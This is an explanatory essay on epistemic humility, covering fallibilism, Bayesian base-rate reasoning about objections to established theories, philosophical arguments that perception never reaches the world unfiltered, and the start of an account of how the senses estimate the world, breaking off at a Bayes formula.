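# Epistemic humility about perception and scientific models, and when to revise established theories

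## What epistemic humility claims, and the ideas needed to judge it

Epistemic humility means holding beliefs with no more confidence than one's evidence and access to the facts warrant. The best-known wording of this rule is David Hume's, from the eighteenth century, that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". The rule is harder to follow in science than in most of daily life because people can study atoms, distant galaxies and the remote past only through senses, instruments and concepts, yet they hold detailed and often very successful theories about all of them. How much confidence such theories deserve and when to revise them are questions for epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and the philosophy of science.

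This subject involves three claims: that all knowledge of the world comes through experience, that scientific models are reasoned guesses which go beyond anything anyone has observed, and that objections to established theories usually fail. An established theory here is one that the relevant specialists accept and use after wide and varied testing. An objection is a claim, with or without new data, that such a theory is wrong and needs revision.

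The philosopher of science Norton (2025) gives a careful version of the claim about experience in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*: only experience can support contingent propositions, meaning those that could have been false. This concerns the reasons for believing a theory. John Locke made a stronger claim about where theories come from, comparing the mind to white paper on which experience writes. The physicist Deutsch (2011) rejects Locke's picture in *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that nobody reads theories directly from nature and that scientific theories are "bold conjectures" that human minds create. Norton and Deutsch disagree about much else, but their views here are compatible, since experience can be the only way to judge an idea without being its source. Norton also points out in *Why not Big E*, another chapter of the same work, that scientists can correct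 any individual observation, and that they often do so on the basis of a theory.

The philosopher Lipton (2005) observes in *The truth about science* that scientists and their instruments have contact with only a tiny portion of the world, yet scientists use that contact to tell an extensive story about its past, present and future. Other stories would always have fitted the same data.

The claim that objections usually fail is different because it concerns a frequency, which only a count could establish. Many people who make the claim have not counted. A post from The NESS (2022), a sceptics' society, warns that people who think they have proved that the world's scientists have been wrong for a century are probably suffering from hubris. A contributor to Physics Forums, a discussion site, thinks laypeople overrate an outsider's chances because they have Newton the student and Einstein the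 patent clerk in mind. This explanation is plausible, since the objectors who failed are not famous, but it is still an impression.

If everything people know reaches them through fallible senses, and if theories are guesses, then it seems reasonable to doubt any accepted theory. But if nearly everyone who attacks accepted theories turns out to be wrong, it seems reasonable to trust those theories. None of these three claims entails another. In Locke's view, experience is the only source of knowledge, yet theories are not guesses. Someone could also hold that theories are guesses and that reason alone settles some of them. And a young science in which half of all objections succeeded would still rest on experience and consist of guesses.

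A long record of failed objections does not prove a theory true, either. There are many more ways to be wrong than right, so critics of a false theory can fail one after another. Newton's mechanics was already inexact in the eighteenth century, but a critic who attacked it then for a bad reason was still mistaken. The points about experience and guesswork also apply to anyone who proposes an alternative to an accepted theory, since they have the same senses as everybody else and are also guessing. Reflection on perception and models can therefore lower the confidence anyone should have in any theory, but it does not favor the alternative over the accepted theory.

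### Fallibilism, scepticism and relativism

Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be well justified, or even count as knowledge, although its support does not guarantee its truth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word in the nineteenth century, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, almost all epistemologists now accept the label. If the premises of a deductive inference are true, so is its conclusion, but an inductive inference, such as one from past observations to a general law, only makes its conclusion more likely. As Norton observes, support so strong that it left no possibility of error would no longer be inductive. If experience supports contingent claims about the world only by induction, no such claim is ever completely safe from error.

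Fallibilism holds that scientific theories could be false. People often mistake it for the claim that they all are, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a misreading of "fallible". The encyclopedia also separates rational doubt from felt doubt. A person may feel no doubt where the evidence leaves room for some, or feel a great deal out of obstinacy or a misunderstanding of the evidence. Fallibilism concerns only whether the evidence leaves room for doubt, which does not by itself mean that a theory should be rejected.

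Simple arithmetic makes this position less paradoxical. If a science has 100 independent results and each deserves 99% confidence, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A scientist should expect at least one error and still be highly confident in each result. Norton draws the same conclusion from the lottery paradox, in which one can be confident that any given ticket will lose while knowing that one ticket will win. Knowing that science has been wrong before is very little help in identifying which of today's results is wrong.

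Scepticism here means the view that we know nothing about the world, or have no good reason to believe anything about it. Sceptics often start from the same facts as fallibilists but add the premise that knowledge requires a guarantee, which fallibilists reject. In *Fallibilism*, Rescher (1998) describes the fallibilist position as the view that scientific knowledge is available but always provisional. Norton goes further and would drop the requirement that knowledge be true, since nobody can check the truth of a contingent claim except by gathering more fallible support. Most epistemologists keep the requirement. The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", and it matters little for assessing objections, which requires knowing how strong the support is.

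Norton answers the more extreme sceptical stories, such as the one in which each of us is an electrically stimulated brain in a vat, by saying that there is massive evidence for the ordinary world and none for the vat. A sceptic will reply that the evidence would look the same from inside the vat. Norton's answer does not rule out that possibility, but it removes any reason to believe that we are in a vat. This kind of doubt also can't support an objection to a particular theory, because it applies equally to the theory, the objection and the instruments we might use to decide between them.

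Relativism is the view that truth depends on the believer, or on the believer's culture or concepts. Karl Popper used the word somewhat more broadly. Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) says that he counted as a relativist anyone who thinks the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because there is no rational way to choose. Popper replied that inquiry needs the idea of truth as a standard to aim at, and with it the idea that a theory can be mistaken, but does not need a criterion that certifies truths. Fallibilism fits badly with relativism, because if a belief were true for whoever held it, nobody could be mistaken and there would be no reason for epistemic humility.

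Scientific realism is the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are typically approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things such as protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* notes that realists are generally fallibilists. Their opponents include instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for predicting what we can observe.

### Grades of revision

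"The theory is wrong" can mean very different things, and the odds that the speaker is right differ accordingly.

The mildest revision changes a value or a detail. In 1929 the astronomer Edwin Hubble estimated that the speed at which galaxies recede rises by about 500 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) of distance. Modern measurements give about 70, but astronomers still accept the law that more distant galaxies recede faster.

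A revision can also limit the range in which a theory holds. Einstein's general theory of relativity is the best available theory of gravity, but Norton reports that it is widely expected to fail at very small, quantum scales. Physicists likewise expect quantum theory to fail in very intense gravitational fields. Norton advises being very confident in each theory within its tested range and less confident towards the domains where it is likely to fail. The claim that Einstein was wrong is therefore very probably true if it means that general relativity is not the last word on gravity, but very probably false if it means that the theory gives the wrong answer for starlight passing the Sun.

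The deepest revision replaces a theory's account of what exists. Scientists first developed thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, on the assumption that heat is a fluid called caloric, which later scientists rejected. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, still count classical thermodynamics among the great successes of science, with correct predictions about all kinds of substances over almost two centuries. So scientists can change their view of what heat is and still keep most of the calculations. The central dispute between realists and their critics is about how often such changes have happened and what they imply for present theories.

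One episode can involve more than one grade. When general relativity replaced Newton's theory around 1920, it limited the range of Newton's equations, which engineers still use for bridges and most spacecraft. It also replaced a force acting across space with the curvature of spacetime.

We can expect deep revisions to succeed less often than shallow ones, because a new account of what exists has to recover everything the old one got right and then do better somewhere, while a new value only has to improve on some earlier measurements. This is only a tendency, since a constant that many laboratories have measured by different methods may be harder to revise than one group's proposal of a speculative particle.

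### Bayes' rule and base rates

To combine a general expectation that objections fail with the evidence for a particular objection, one needs a rule, and probability theory has one. Odds are a convenient way to write it. A probability of 1 in 4 is the same as odds of 1 to 3, one chance for and three against. In the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

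The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence in question, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence e:

P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". If someone thinks one suspect is twice as likely to be guilty as another, and then finds a clue that is three times as probable if the first suspect did it as if the second did, the odds rise from 2:1 to 6:1.

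The standard example is a medical test, which Magnus and Callender use in their discussion of realism. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case, but 5% of healthy people also test positive. A patient tests positive, and nothing else is known about them. How likely is the patient to have the disease?

The prior odds of illness are 1 to 999. A positive result has probability 1 if the patient is ill and 0.05 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 20 to 999, or roughly 1 to 50, which is a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same result. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

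Most people get this wrong, including people whose work depends on it. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues put the question to 60 students and doctors at Harvard, and 11 answered correctly, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post. Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at a single hospital and published the results in 2014. *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015) reports that 14 of their 61 respondents answered correctly and 27 said 95%. People who answer 95% reverse a conditional probability. They know that 5% of healthy people test positive, and wrongly conclude that 5% of the people who test positive are healthy.

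The 95% answer leaves out the base rate, the share of cases in a class that have a given property, which here is 1 in 1,000. This mistake is called base rate neglect. The test is still useful, since a positive result raises the chance of disease about twentyfold. Magnus and Callender point out that a hospital could now give a better and more expensive test to 51 people instead of 1,000. Repeating the cheaper test would also help if its errors were independent each time. A second positive would bring the probability to about 29%, and a third to about 89%. But if the false positives came from some lasting peculiarity of a patient's blood, repeating the test would add nothing.

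The base rate also depends on the reference class, the group from which it is taken. Suppose the patient comes from a group exposed to the infection, in which 1 person in 10 is ill. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, and after a positive result from the same test, the probability that the patient is ill is about 69%.

Objections to established theories have the same structure. The base rate is the share of objections that prove right, and the positive result is whatever makes a particular objection look convincing, such as a surprising measurement or an argument with no obvious flaw. Wrong objections sometimes look convincing too, so if right ones are rare enough, most of the convincing ones will be wrong, even when looking convincing is a fairly good sign of being right. A clinic can measure how common a disease is and how often its test is wrong, but nobody has comparable figures for objections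 in general. The choice of reference class matters at least as much as it does for the patient. The claims that a constant is off in the fourth decimal place and that electrons do not exist are both objections to accepted physics, but it would be a mistake to give them the same prior odds.

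## The argument that we never perceive the world unfiltered

People know the world only through their senses, instruments and concepts. This claim, called mediated access, is hard to dispute. But many philosophers have drawn from it the much stronger conclusion that people perceive only appearances and never the things themselves. If they are right, no observation bears on the world in the way scientists suppose, so the premises that connect the two claims matter.

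A perception is veridical if it represents its object accurately in the respect in question. In an illusion, someone perceives a real object that looks different from the way it is. In a hallucination, someone seems to perceive an object that is not there.

### Illusion, hallucination and the causal chain

Suppose that a white wall looks yellow in peculiar lighting. Slightly shortened from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), the argument from illusion goes like this:

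1. The wall looks yellow to someone, although it is white.
2. Whenever something looks yellow to someone, that person is directly aware of something that really is yellow.
3. The wall is not yellow, so the person is not directly aware of the wall.
4. Veridical experiences are of the same kind as illusions.
5. So nobody is ever directly aware of a wall, or of any other physical object, even when it looks just as it is.

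The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which the philosopher Howard Robinson calls the Phenomenal Principle. C. D. Broad defended it in 1923 with the example of a round penny that looks elliptical from an angle. If nothing elliptical is before the mind, he asked, why does the penny look elliptical and not some other shape? The question is fair, but it can be answered without supposing that anything elliptical is before the mind. A weather map can show rain over a dry city without anything on the map being wet. Intentionalists, who think experiences represent the world much as maps and beliefs do, hold that an experience can likewise represent a white wall as yellow when nothing yellow exists.

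Craig French and Lee Walters found a further gap at step 3. Even if the person is aware of some yellow thing that is not the wall, they may also be aware of the wall. Step 3 therefore needs the assumption that awareness of the yellow thing excludes awareness of the wall, and it is not obvious why it should.

The argument from hallucination does without the Phenomenal Principle:

1. Someone could have an experience that they could not tell apart from seeing a snow-covered churchyard, although no churchyard was there.
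2. In that experience they would not be directly aware of a churchyard.
3. Veridical experiences are of the same kind as such hallucinations.
4. So nobody is directly aware of a churchyard even when one is there.

Here the argument depends mainly on premise 3. If a person cannot tell two experiences apart, that is some reason to think they are the same kind of thing, but it is not proof.

Two more arguments start from the physics and physiology of perception. The first concerns the causal chain:

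1. Someone sees a tree only because light from it reaches the eye and starts a series of events that ends in the brain.
2. The last event is enough for the experience. If a surgeon produced the same brain state with no tree present, the experience would be the same.
3. So the person is directly aware of something at the end of the chain, in the mind or brain, and not of the tree at its beginning.

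The second concerns the time lag. Bertrand Russell made much of the fact that sunlight takes about eight minutes to arrive, so that if the Sun had gone out five minutes ago, people would still see it shining. With a star the case is more striking:

1. Light from a star can take thousands of years to reach us, and by then the star may no longer exist.
2. Nobody can be directly aware of something that no longer exists.
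3. So a person who seems to see such a star is directly aware of something else.
4. All perception involves some delay, and all of it is of the same kind.
5. So nobody is ever directly aware of the physical object they seem to see.

The argument from the causal chain confuses what produces an experience with what the experience is of. A letter announcing a wedding is made of ink and paper, but it is about the wedding. Premise 2 would help only if "the same" meant the same in kind, and the argument would then repeat the one from hallucination. The second premise of the time-lag argument assumes that people can perceive only what exists at that moment. Without this assumption, the delay shows that we see things as they were, eight minutes ago for the Sun and about a tenth of a second ago for a nearby tree. Astronomers correct for such delays, which they could hardly do if the light carried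 no information about the star.

To conclude from the four arguments that we perceive only appearances, we need another premise, that in every experience we are directly aware of something. Sense-datum theorists accept this premise and call the objects of direct awareness sense-data. Most of them still think that people perceive trees and walls indirectly, by way of sense-data. Critics object that this puts a veil between the mind and the world. The theorists reply that we also use words to talk about things, and nobody objects that words put a veil between us and those things.

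### Locke, Berkeley and Kant

Locke held that the mind knows things only through the ideas they produce in it. He thought that our ideas of shape, size, motion and solidity resemble qualities in the objects, while our ideas of colour, taste and warmth do not. Lukewarm water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other, and it can't be both. Instead, the water has a power, due to the motion of its minute parts, to produce both feelings. Locke asked how the mind, if it perceives nothing but its own ideas, can know that any of them agree with things. He answered that the mind cannot make up simple ideas for itself, so they must come from things acting on it.

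In 1710, George Berkeley accepted Locke's starting point but rejected his answer. He argued that apparent size and shape vary with the observer's position just as warmth does, so if variation shows that warmth is only in the mind, it shows the same about shape. He also thought that an idea can resemble only another idea, and that nobody can compare an idea with an object they never perceive. He concluded that there is no matter behind the ideas, and that trees and tables are collections of ideas that God produces in us in a regular order.

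Immanuel Kant argued that space, time and causality are forms the human mind brings to experience. People can therefore have real knowledge of objects as they appear, including the knowledge in Newton's physics, but not of things in themselves, which Kant still held to exist. His contemporary Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi objected that Kant seemed to know a good deal about these unknowable things, such as that they exist and have something to do with what we perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*, philosophers who claim that we can never know something still have to answer this objection by stating exactly what knowledge we lack.

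### Langton and Lewis on intrinsic properties

Rae Langton answers, in her 1998 book on Kant, that we lack knowledge of intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has independently of its relations to anything else. Lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare summarize her reading in two theses. The first is that things in themselves are substances with intrinsic properties, while phenomena are the relational properties of those substances. The second is that we have no knowledge of the intrinsic properties. The notes quote Kant's remark that "we have no insight whatsoever into the intrinsic nature of things". In *Reply to Lorne Falkenstein*, Langton (2011) insists that this is humility and not idealism, the view that reality is in some way mental. On her reading, phenomena are not in the mind, and physics describes real features of real things.

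Her argument has roughly this form:

1. People can know a thing only in so far as it affects them, directly or through their instruments.
2. A thing affects them through its causal powers.
3. Its intrinsic properties do not fix those powers. With different laws of nature, the same properties could have gone with different powers.
4. So people cannot know its intrinsic properties.

Physicists describe mass, for example, by how massive bodies resist acceleration and attract one another. This description doesn't specify what a massive body is like apart from that behaviour. But James Van Cleve objected that the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise, since one thing can be a guide to another even if the two are distinct. If Hume was right that causal laws are never necessary, then nothing about any object fixes its effects on us, and by the same reasoning we would know nothing at all.

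The American philosopher David Lewis thought that Langton's conclusion was true, whether or not it was Kant's, and he argued for it in another way. Suppose that physicists one day have a complete and true theory T, which mentions mass, charge and other fundamental properties. Following a method of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, replace the name of each property with a variable:

There are properties x₁, x₂, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

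This sentence describes a set of roles and asserts that something fills them. It has the same observable consequences as T, so any observation that supports T supports it equally. If the property that fills the mass role and the property that fills the charge role changed places, but the roles stayed the same, everything would look the same. Lewis also imagined replacing a property with an "idler", a fundamental property that exists but plays no part in the laws, or with an "alien" one that exists only in other possible worlds. Since no experiment could reveal the difference, people can know that something plays the mass role but not which property it is. Leuenberger's *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* (2010) observes that if Lewis's argument is sound, science cannot achieve one of its ambitions, to discover the fundamental properties.

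This "Ramseyan humility" assumes that a property has an identity beyond what it does. Dispositionalists deny this. If mass is just the tendency to resist acceleration and attract other masses, there is no further property to swap. James Ladyman and Don Ross go further and argue that quantum physics is best understood without individual objects that have intrinsic natures. J. J. C. Smart instead defended the view that physicists may already be measuring intrinsic properties. We test claims about length by comparing objects, but he thought it was a mistake to infer that length itself is only a relation.

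Ann Whittle objects that Lewis's standard for identifying a property is too strict. We identify Napoleon by what he did, and nobody thinks we fail to know who he was because someone else could have done the same. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that Lewis's stricter standard is still one legitimate sense of identifying something. That seems right, but on Lewis's own account there may be little to know about the property beyond its bare identity, so we may be missing little. Lewis wasn't troubled by this ignorance, asking, "Whoever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?"

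Langton and Lewis use "humility" to mean a limit on what people can know, not a rule about how confident to be. Someone could accept the limit and still be very confident of every equation in physics.

### Stove's worst argument in the world

Langton and Lewis supply premises about properties and laws. The Australian philosopher David Stove complained that many others had reached similar conclusions from mediated access alone. In 1985, as Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, relates, Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. He gave himself the prize for the following:

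We can know things only as they relate to us, or only through our forms of perception and understanding, or only insofar as they fit our conceptual schemes. So we cannot know things as they are in themselves.

Alan Olding, an Australian philosopher like Stove, summed up the argument as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Stove's parody of it concerns oysters. We can eat oysters only if they meet the physiological and chemical conditions for being eaten, and therefore "we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves". The conclusion is absurd because when those conditions are met, we eat the oyster itself. Likewise, the conditions under which a person can know a thing are conditions for knowing the thing itself.

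The argument is appealing partly because its premise, "We know things only as they are related to us," has two meanings. It can mean that we must stand in some relation to a thing to know it. This is true, but it doesn't limit what we can find out about the thing. A thermometer must be in the bath to register its temperature, but the bath has that temperature whether or not anyone measures it. The premise can also mean that we know only facts about how things relate to us. This would support the conclusion, but it almost restates the conclusion, and the fact that we have eyes and concepts doesn't show that it is true.

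Stove was thinking mainly of idealists such as Berkeley, who argued that nobody can conceive of a tree existing outside the mind, because in conceiving of it they have the tree in mind. Stove called this argument "the Gem". It confuses the thought, which is in the mind, with the tree that the thought is about. Franklin finds the same pattern in more recent writers, including followers of Thomas Kuhn, the historian who held that scientists see the world through a shared paradigm. Franklin credits the philosopher Alan Musgrave with noticing that hyphens are a warning sign. For example, one writer on realism says that all our information is about "interacted-with-things", as if these were different from things. Musgrave (1999), in *Conceptual idealism and Stove's gem*, describes a Dutch sociologist who maintained that new entities came into being when psychologists invented the concept of a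 person with an IQ two standard deviations above the mean. Musgrave objected that inventing a concept would then be a second way of creating people.

Some sociologists of science argue that because social causes act on scientists' brains, those causes completely explain the content of scientific theories. Franklin replies that a pocket calculator's wiring explains why it shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but a full explanation also has to mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because engineers designed the wiring to follow arithmetic. Similarly, explaining what caused someone to hold a belief doesn't rule out that the belief is true, or even that they hold it because it is true.

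Stove's objection defeats the bare inference but not arguments that add a substantial premise, as Franklin acknowledges. He grants that Stove could find a few small Gems in Kant, but says that Kant's main arguments are of other kinds. Kant relied on antinomies (pairs of apparently sound proofs with contradictory conclusions), on arguments about what makes experience possible, and on the mental activity needed for geometry and counting. Classical scepticism isn't an instance of the worst argument either. The ancient sceptics argued from symmetry, claiming that no mark distinguishes true appearances from false ones, so there is no reason to prefer the belief that the world is as it seems. Franklin also concedes that how to get from experience to the world is a real problem. He thinks Stove's opponents went wrong by declaring at once that it couldn't be solved.

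### Direct contact

Franklin groups the replies to this argument into three plans. The first, which he attributes to Wittgenstein and to Stove himself, is to deny that we were ever cut off from the world. On this view, people are in contact with the world as thermostats are, and any remaining questions are scientific. This is a form of direct realism, the view that we directly perceive ordinary objects that exist whether or not anyone perceives them.

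Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave direct realists one of their best replies. Hume had argued that because a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, while the real table stays the same size, we can't be seeing the real table. Reid distinguished the table's real size, which we measure in feet, from its apparent size, the angle it takes up in the field of view. A table of constant real size must take up a smaller angle at a greater distance, so the change in appearance is what we would expect if we were seeing the real table. Reid also asked why a philosopher should trust reason but distrust the senses, when both are natural faculties and neither has a better warrant.

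J. L. Austin attacked the argument from illusion in lectures published in 1962. When a straight stick looks bent because part of it is under water, Austin held, we see a straight stick partly under water, and there is no need to suppose a second, bent object in the mind. He also rejected the assumption that things that look alike must be alike in nature, since a bar of soap can look just like a lemon.

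Disjunctivists apply a similar thought to hallucination. They accept that nobody could tell a perfect hallucination of a churchyard from the sight of one, but deny that the two are fundamentally the same kind of experience. On their view, the churchyard is itself part of the experience of seeing it, so that kind of experience could not occur without it. At most, the two cases share the fact that each is either a perception of a churchyard or a hallucination of one.

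The obvious reply is that the same cause should have the same effect. If a scientist could produce in someone's brain exactly the state that precedes the sight of a churchyard, the resulting experience should be of the same kind as seeing the churchyard. M. G. F. Martin answers that the same cause isn't enough to make the two experiences the same kind when one of them has the churchyard itself as a constituent.

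Martin's opponents can then reverse the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A hallucination needs only the brain state, which is also present when someone really sees the churchyard, so whatever a hallucination consists of must be present then too. But if that is enough to explain what hallucinating is like, it seems enough to explain what seeing is like, without any role for the actual churchyard. Martin replies that a perfect hallucination has no nature beyond being indistinguishable, by introspection, from seeing. Whatever it explains depends on its relation to real seeing. Many critics find this too thin an account of an experience that may be vivid and detailed.

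Franklin objects to the whole plan on the grounds that experience depends on what is inside the head, and that calling perception "direct" doesn't change this. Disjunctivists deny the first claim, so the objection isn't conclusive. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article separates the question of what perception is from the question of how we know that our perceptions are right, and disjunctivism answers the first much better than the second. It blocks the inference from "we could be hallucinating" to "we perceive only appearances". But a person who is seeing a churchyard may be in direct contact with it and still be unable to prove that they are really seeing it.

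Even if we perceive objects directly, we can still be wrong about them. Michael Tooley's notes on *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* list common-sense beliefs that physics has given us good reason to drop, such as the belief that matter fills most of the space a coin takes up.

### A divine guarantee

Descartes thought that a God who is no deceiver would not have given us senses that systematically mislead us. Medieval philosophers relied on a divinely implanted power of insight. Few people now hold this idea, but Franklin reports an ingenious modern argument for something like it from the philosopher Richard Taylor. A passenger on a train sees stones on a hillside that seem to spell out a welcome to Wales. The passenger can take the stones as a reason to think that the train is entering Wales only if he believes that someone arranged them, rather than that they rolled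 there by chance. Taylor thought that, in the same way, if our senses arose by a purely natural process, we can't treat what they present to us as a message about anything else.

The analogy leaves out natural signs. Nobody arranged the rings in a tree trunk, yet they are good evidence of the tree's age, because the seasons regularly produce them. Evidence requires a reliable connection, and intention is only one source of that. Taylor's supporters can answer that we learn about such connections through the senses, so using them to defend the senses would be circular. This is true, but Descartes has the same problem, because he needed to trust his own reasoning to prove that God exists and relied on God to guarantee that reasoning.

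### The best explanation, and the brain in a vat

The third plan is to treat the external world as a hypothesis, supported by inference to the best explanation. A person can infer physical objects from the course of their experience, just as physicists inferred atoms from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Franklin thinks this is the most moderate of the three plans but complains that nobody understands it well enough. He wrote that in 2002 philosophers could not convincingly explain why Berkeley's explanation of experience is worse than the realist's.

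Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, uses probability theory to try to do better. He responds to a sceptic who argues that your experiences are no evidence against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, since it predicts them, and that you have no reason to reject it in advance of experience. The sceptic concludes that you have no reason to reject it at all, and no justification for believing in the world around you.

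Huemer replies that the hypothesis is ambiguous. Its broad form, which is only that scientists are stimulating a brain, predicts almost nothing. He had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours 200 times, and every picture looked like static. Nearly all possible sequences of experience would be just as meaningless. It doesn't help the sceptic much to add that the scientists wouldn't choose at random, because they might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, or flood it with purple. Only a narrow range of aims, together with flawless equipment and programming, would produce an ordinary life with no visible glitches. Orderly experience is much more likely if you are perceiving a world of lasting objects.

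The narrow form of the vat hypothesis adds the claim that the scientists are perfectly simulating an ordinary life. This version does predict your experiences, but the added claim makes it less probable from the start. When the economist Bryan Caplan raised this version with Huemer in 2021, Huemer answered that the added claim lowers the prior probability by at least as much as it raises the likelihood.

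Invented numbers can illustrate the trade. Suppose the broad vat hypothesis and the real-world hypothesis start out equally probable, half of all worlds with lasting objects would give their inhabitants orderly experience, and one vat in a million would. After you have had orderly experience, the odds are 500,000 to 1 in favour of the real world. If the sceptic switches to the narrow hypothesis, orderly experience is certain given the vat, but the prior odds against the vat are now a million to one. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of one half again gives 500,000 to 1 in favour of the real world.

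Huemer offers no figures of his own, and the "one in a million" stands for a judgement about what unknown beings in an unknown world would want to do. He relies on the Principle of Indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give conflicting answers. If a car takes between one and two hours to cover 100 miles, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over times, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds. Huemer prefers 2/3, because the speed explains the time and not the other way round. In the vat case, he says the real world comes out more probable whether we count sequences of experience or the aims and abilities of scientists, so a sceptic who disagrees has to produce another way of counting.

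That is a reasonable demand, but someone could meet it. If we had independent evidence that advanced beings mostly build simulations of ordinary lives, the odds would change a great deal. Huemer accepts something close to this. He says a theory that predicted experiences like ours, and couldn't have accommodated any others equally well, would deserve to be taken seriously, as Copernicus's theory did. It would be a new theory of what the world is like rather than a sceptical one.

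He doesn't try to answer sceptics who think that any chance of error rules out knowledge, and he grants that the vat hypothesis has a probability above zero. A fallibilist doesn't have to rule it out. The sceptic also can't object that such probabilities are unknowable, because saying that our beliefs are unjustified is itself a claim about how well the evidence supports them.

The argument is weaker against Berkeley. If God wants people to be able to plan their lives, Berkeley should expect experience to be orderly. The assumption about God's purposes still makes his hypothesis somewhat less probable, but it is hard to say how much. Huemer notes that theists who make God's intentions specific enough to yield predictions must explain why the world contains so much evil.

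Evidence and simplicity can't answer David Lewis's argument that we don't know which properties fill the roles physics describes. If two worlds differ only in which property fills the mass role, neither is simpler and any observation is equally probable in both, so evidence can't change the odds between them. Jonathan Schaffer had suggested that the standard replies to scepticism would also answer Lewis. Dustin Locke replied that we choose the best explanation by the features that distinguish it from its rivals, and no such feature favours one of these worlds over the other.

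### The conclusion that survives

The argument survives in a weak form. Perception depends on a causal process that can go wrong, and if the world were different, people could still have experiences they couldn't tell from their present ones, as in a perfect hallucination. Beliefs based on perception are therefore fallible, which direct realists can accept too. This leaves open how often the senses are wrong, and about what. Psychologists who treat perception as a kind of statistical estimate give very different answers from those who compare it to a computer's user interface.

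The strong form of the conclusion is that if things have intrinsic natures beyond everything they do, humans can never identify those natures. Lewis's argument makes this conditional claim plausible, at least by his strict standard of identification. Metaphysicians dispute whether such natures exist, and no experiment could settle the question.

The claim that people perceive only appearances is stronger than either. It requires adding either the Phenomenal Principle or two other premises together: that hallucination and perception are the same kind of experience, and that every experience has an object we are directly aware of. Each of these premises has able defenders, but none follows from the fact that we see with eyes and think with concepts.

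## How the senses estimate the world

How the senses work determines how often they are wrong, and about what. When someone looks at a cup on a table, light from a lamp strikes the cup, which absorbs some wavelengths and reflects others. Some of the reflected light enters the eye, and the lens focuses it into an upside-down image on the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells. These cells turn the light into electrical signals, which other cells in the retina combine and compress before the optic nerve carries them to the brain. The result is a percept, the cup as it looks to that person.

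### What the receptors leave out

Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths between roughly 380 and 750 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Electromagnetic radiation ranges from gamma rays, some with wavelengths below a trillionth of a metre, to radio waves many kilometres long. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that look plain to us, and pit vipers detect the infrared radiation of warm prey.

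The eye loses much information even within the visible band. Daylight colour vision depends on three kinds of receptor, each of which responds to a wide range of wavelengths and signals only how strongly the light stimulates it. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths therefore look identical if they stimulate the three kinds equally. Such pairs are called metamers, and screens depend on them. For example, a mixture of red and green light looks yellow even if it contains none of the wavelengths that look yellow on their own.

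The retina has more than 100 million receptors, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. People can report or act on far less. In a 2025 review, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the rate at about 10 bits per second in tasks such as typing, while the senses take in about a billion. The lower figure counts choices among the alternatives in a task, so it may understate how much people experience, but it would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands for the loss to be small.

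A loss of information is not an error. A street map without trees can still have every street in the right place.

### One image, many scenes

Ambiguity is a more serious threat to accuracy. The retinal image is flat, and infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced it. A 4-metre car seen from 40 metres takes up the same visual angle as a 10-centimetre toy car seen from 1 metre. A dim patch may be white paper in shadow or grey paper in the light.

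The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that people resolve such ambiguities by unconscious inference. They see whatever would normally stimulate their senses in that way. His theory also explains what people see when conditions are not normal. If you close an eye and press gently on its outer corner, you see a glow on the side near your nose, because light that reaches the outer part of the retina normally comes from that side. Helmholtz called this an inference because the percept depends on evidence and background assumptions, as a conclusion does, even though nobody consciously reasons through the steps.

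*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) describes some assumptions that vision scientists have identified in the visual system. One is that light usually comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. Another is that objects tend to be compact and symmetrical. Such assumptions may come from an individual's experience or from the evolution of the species.

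### Perception as Bayesian estimation

Bayes' rule makes Helmholtz's idea precise. For a possible scene w and an image x:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x)

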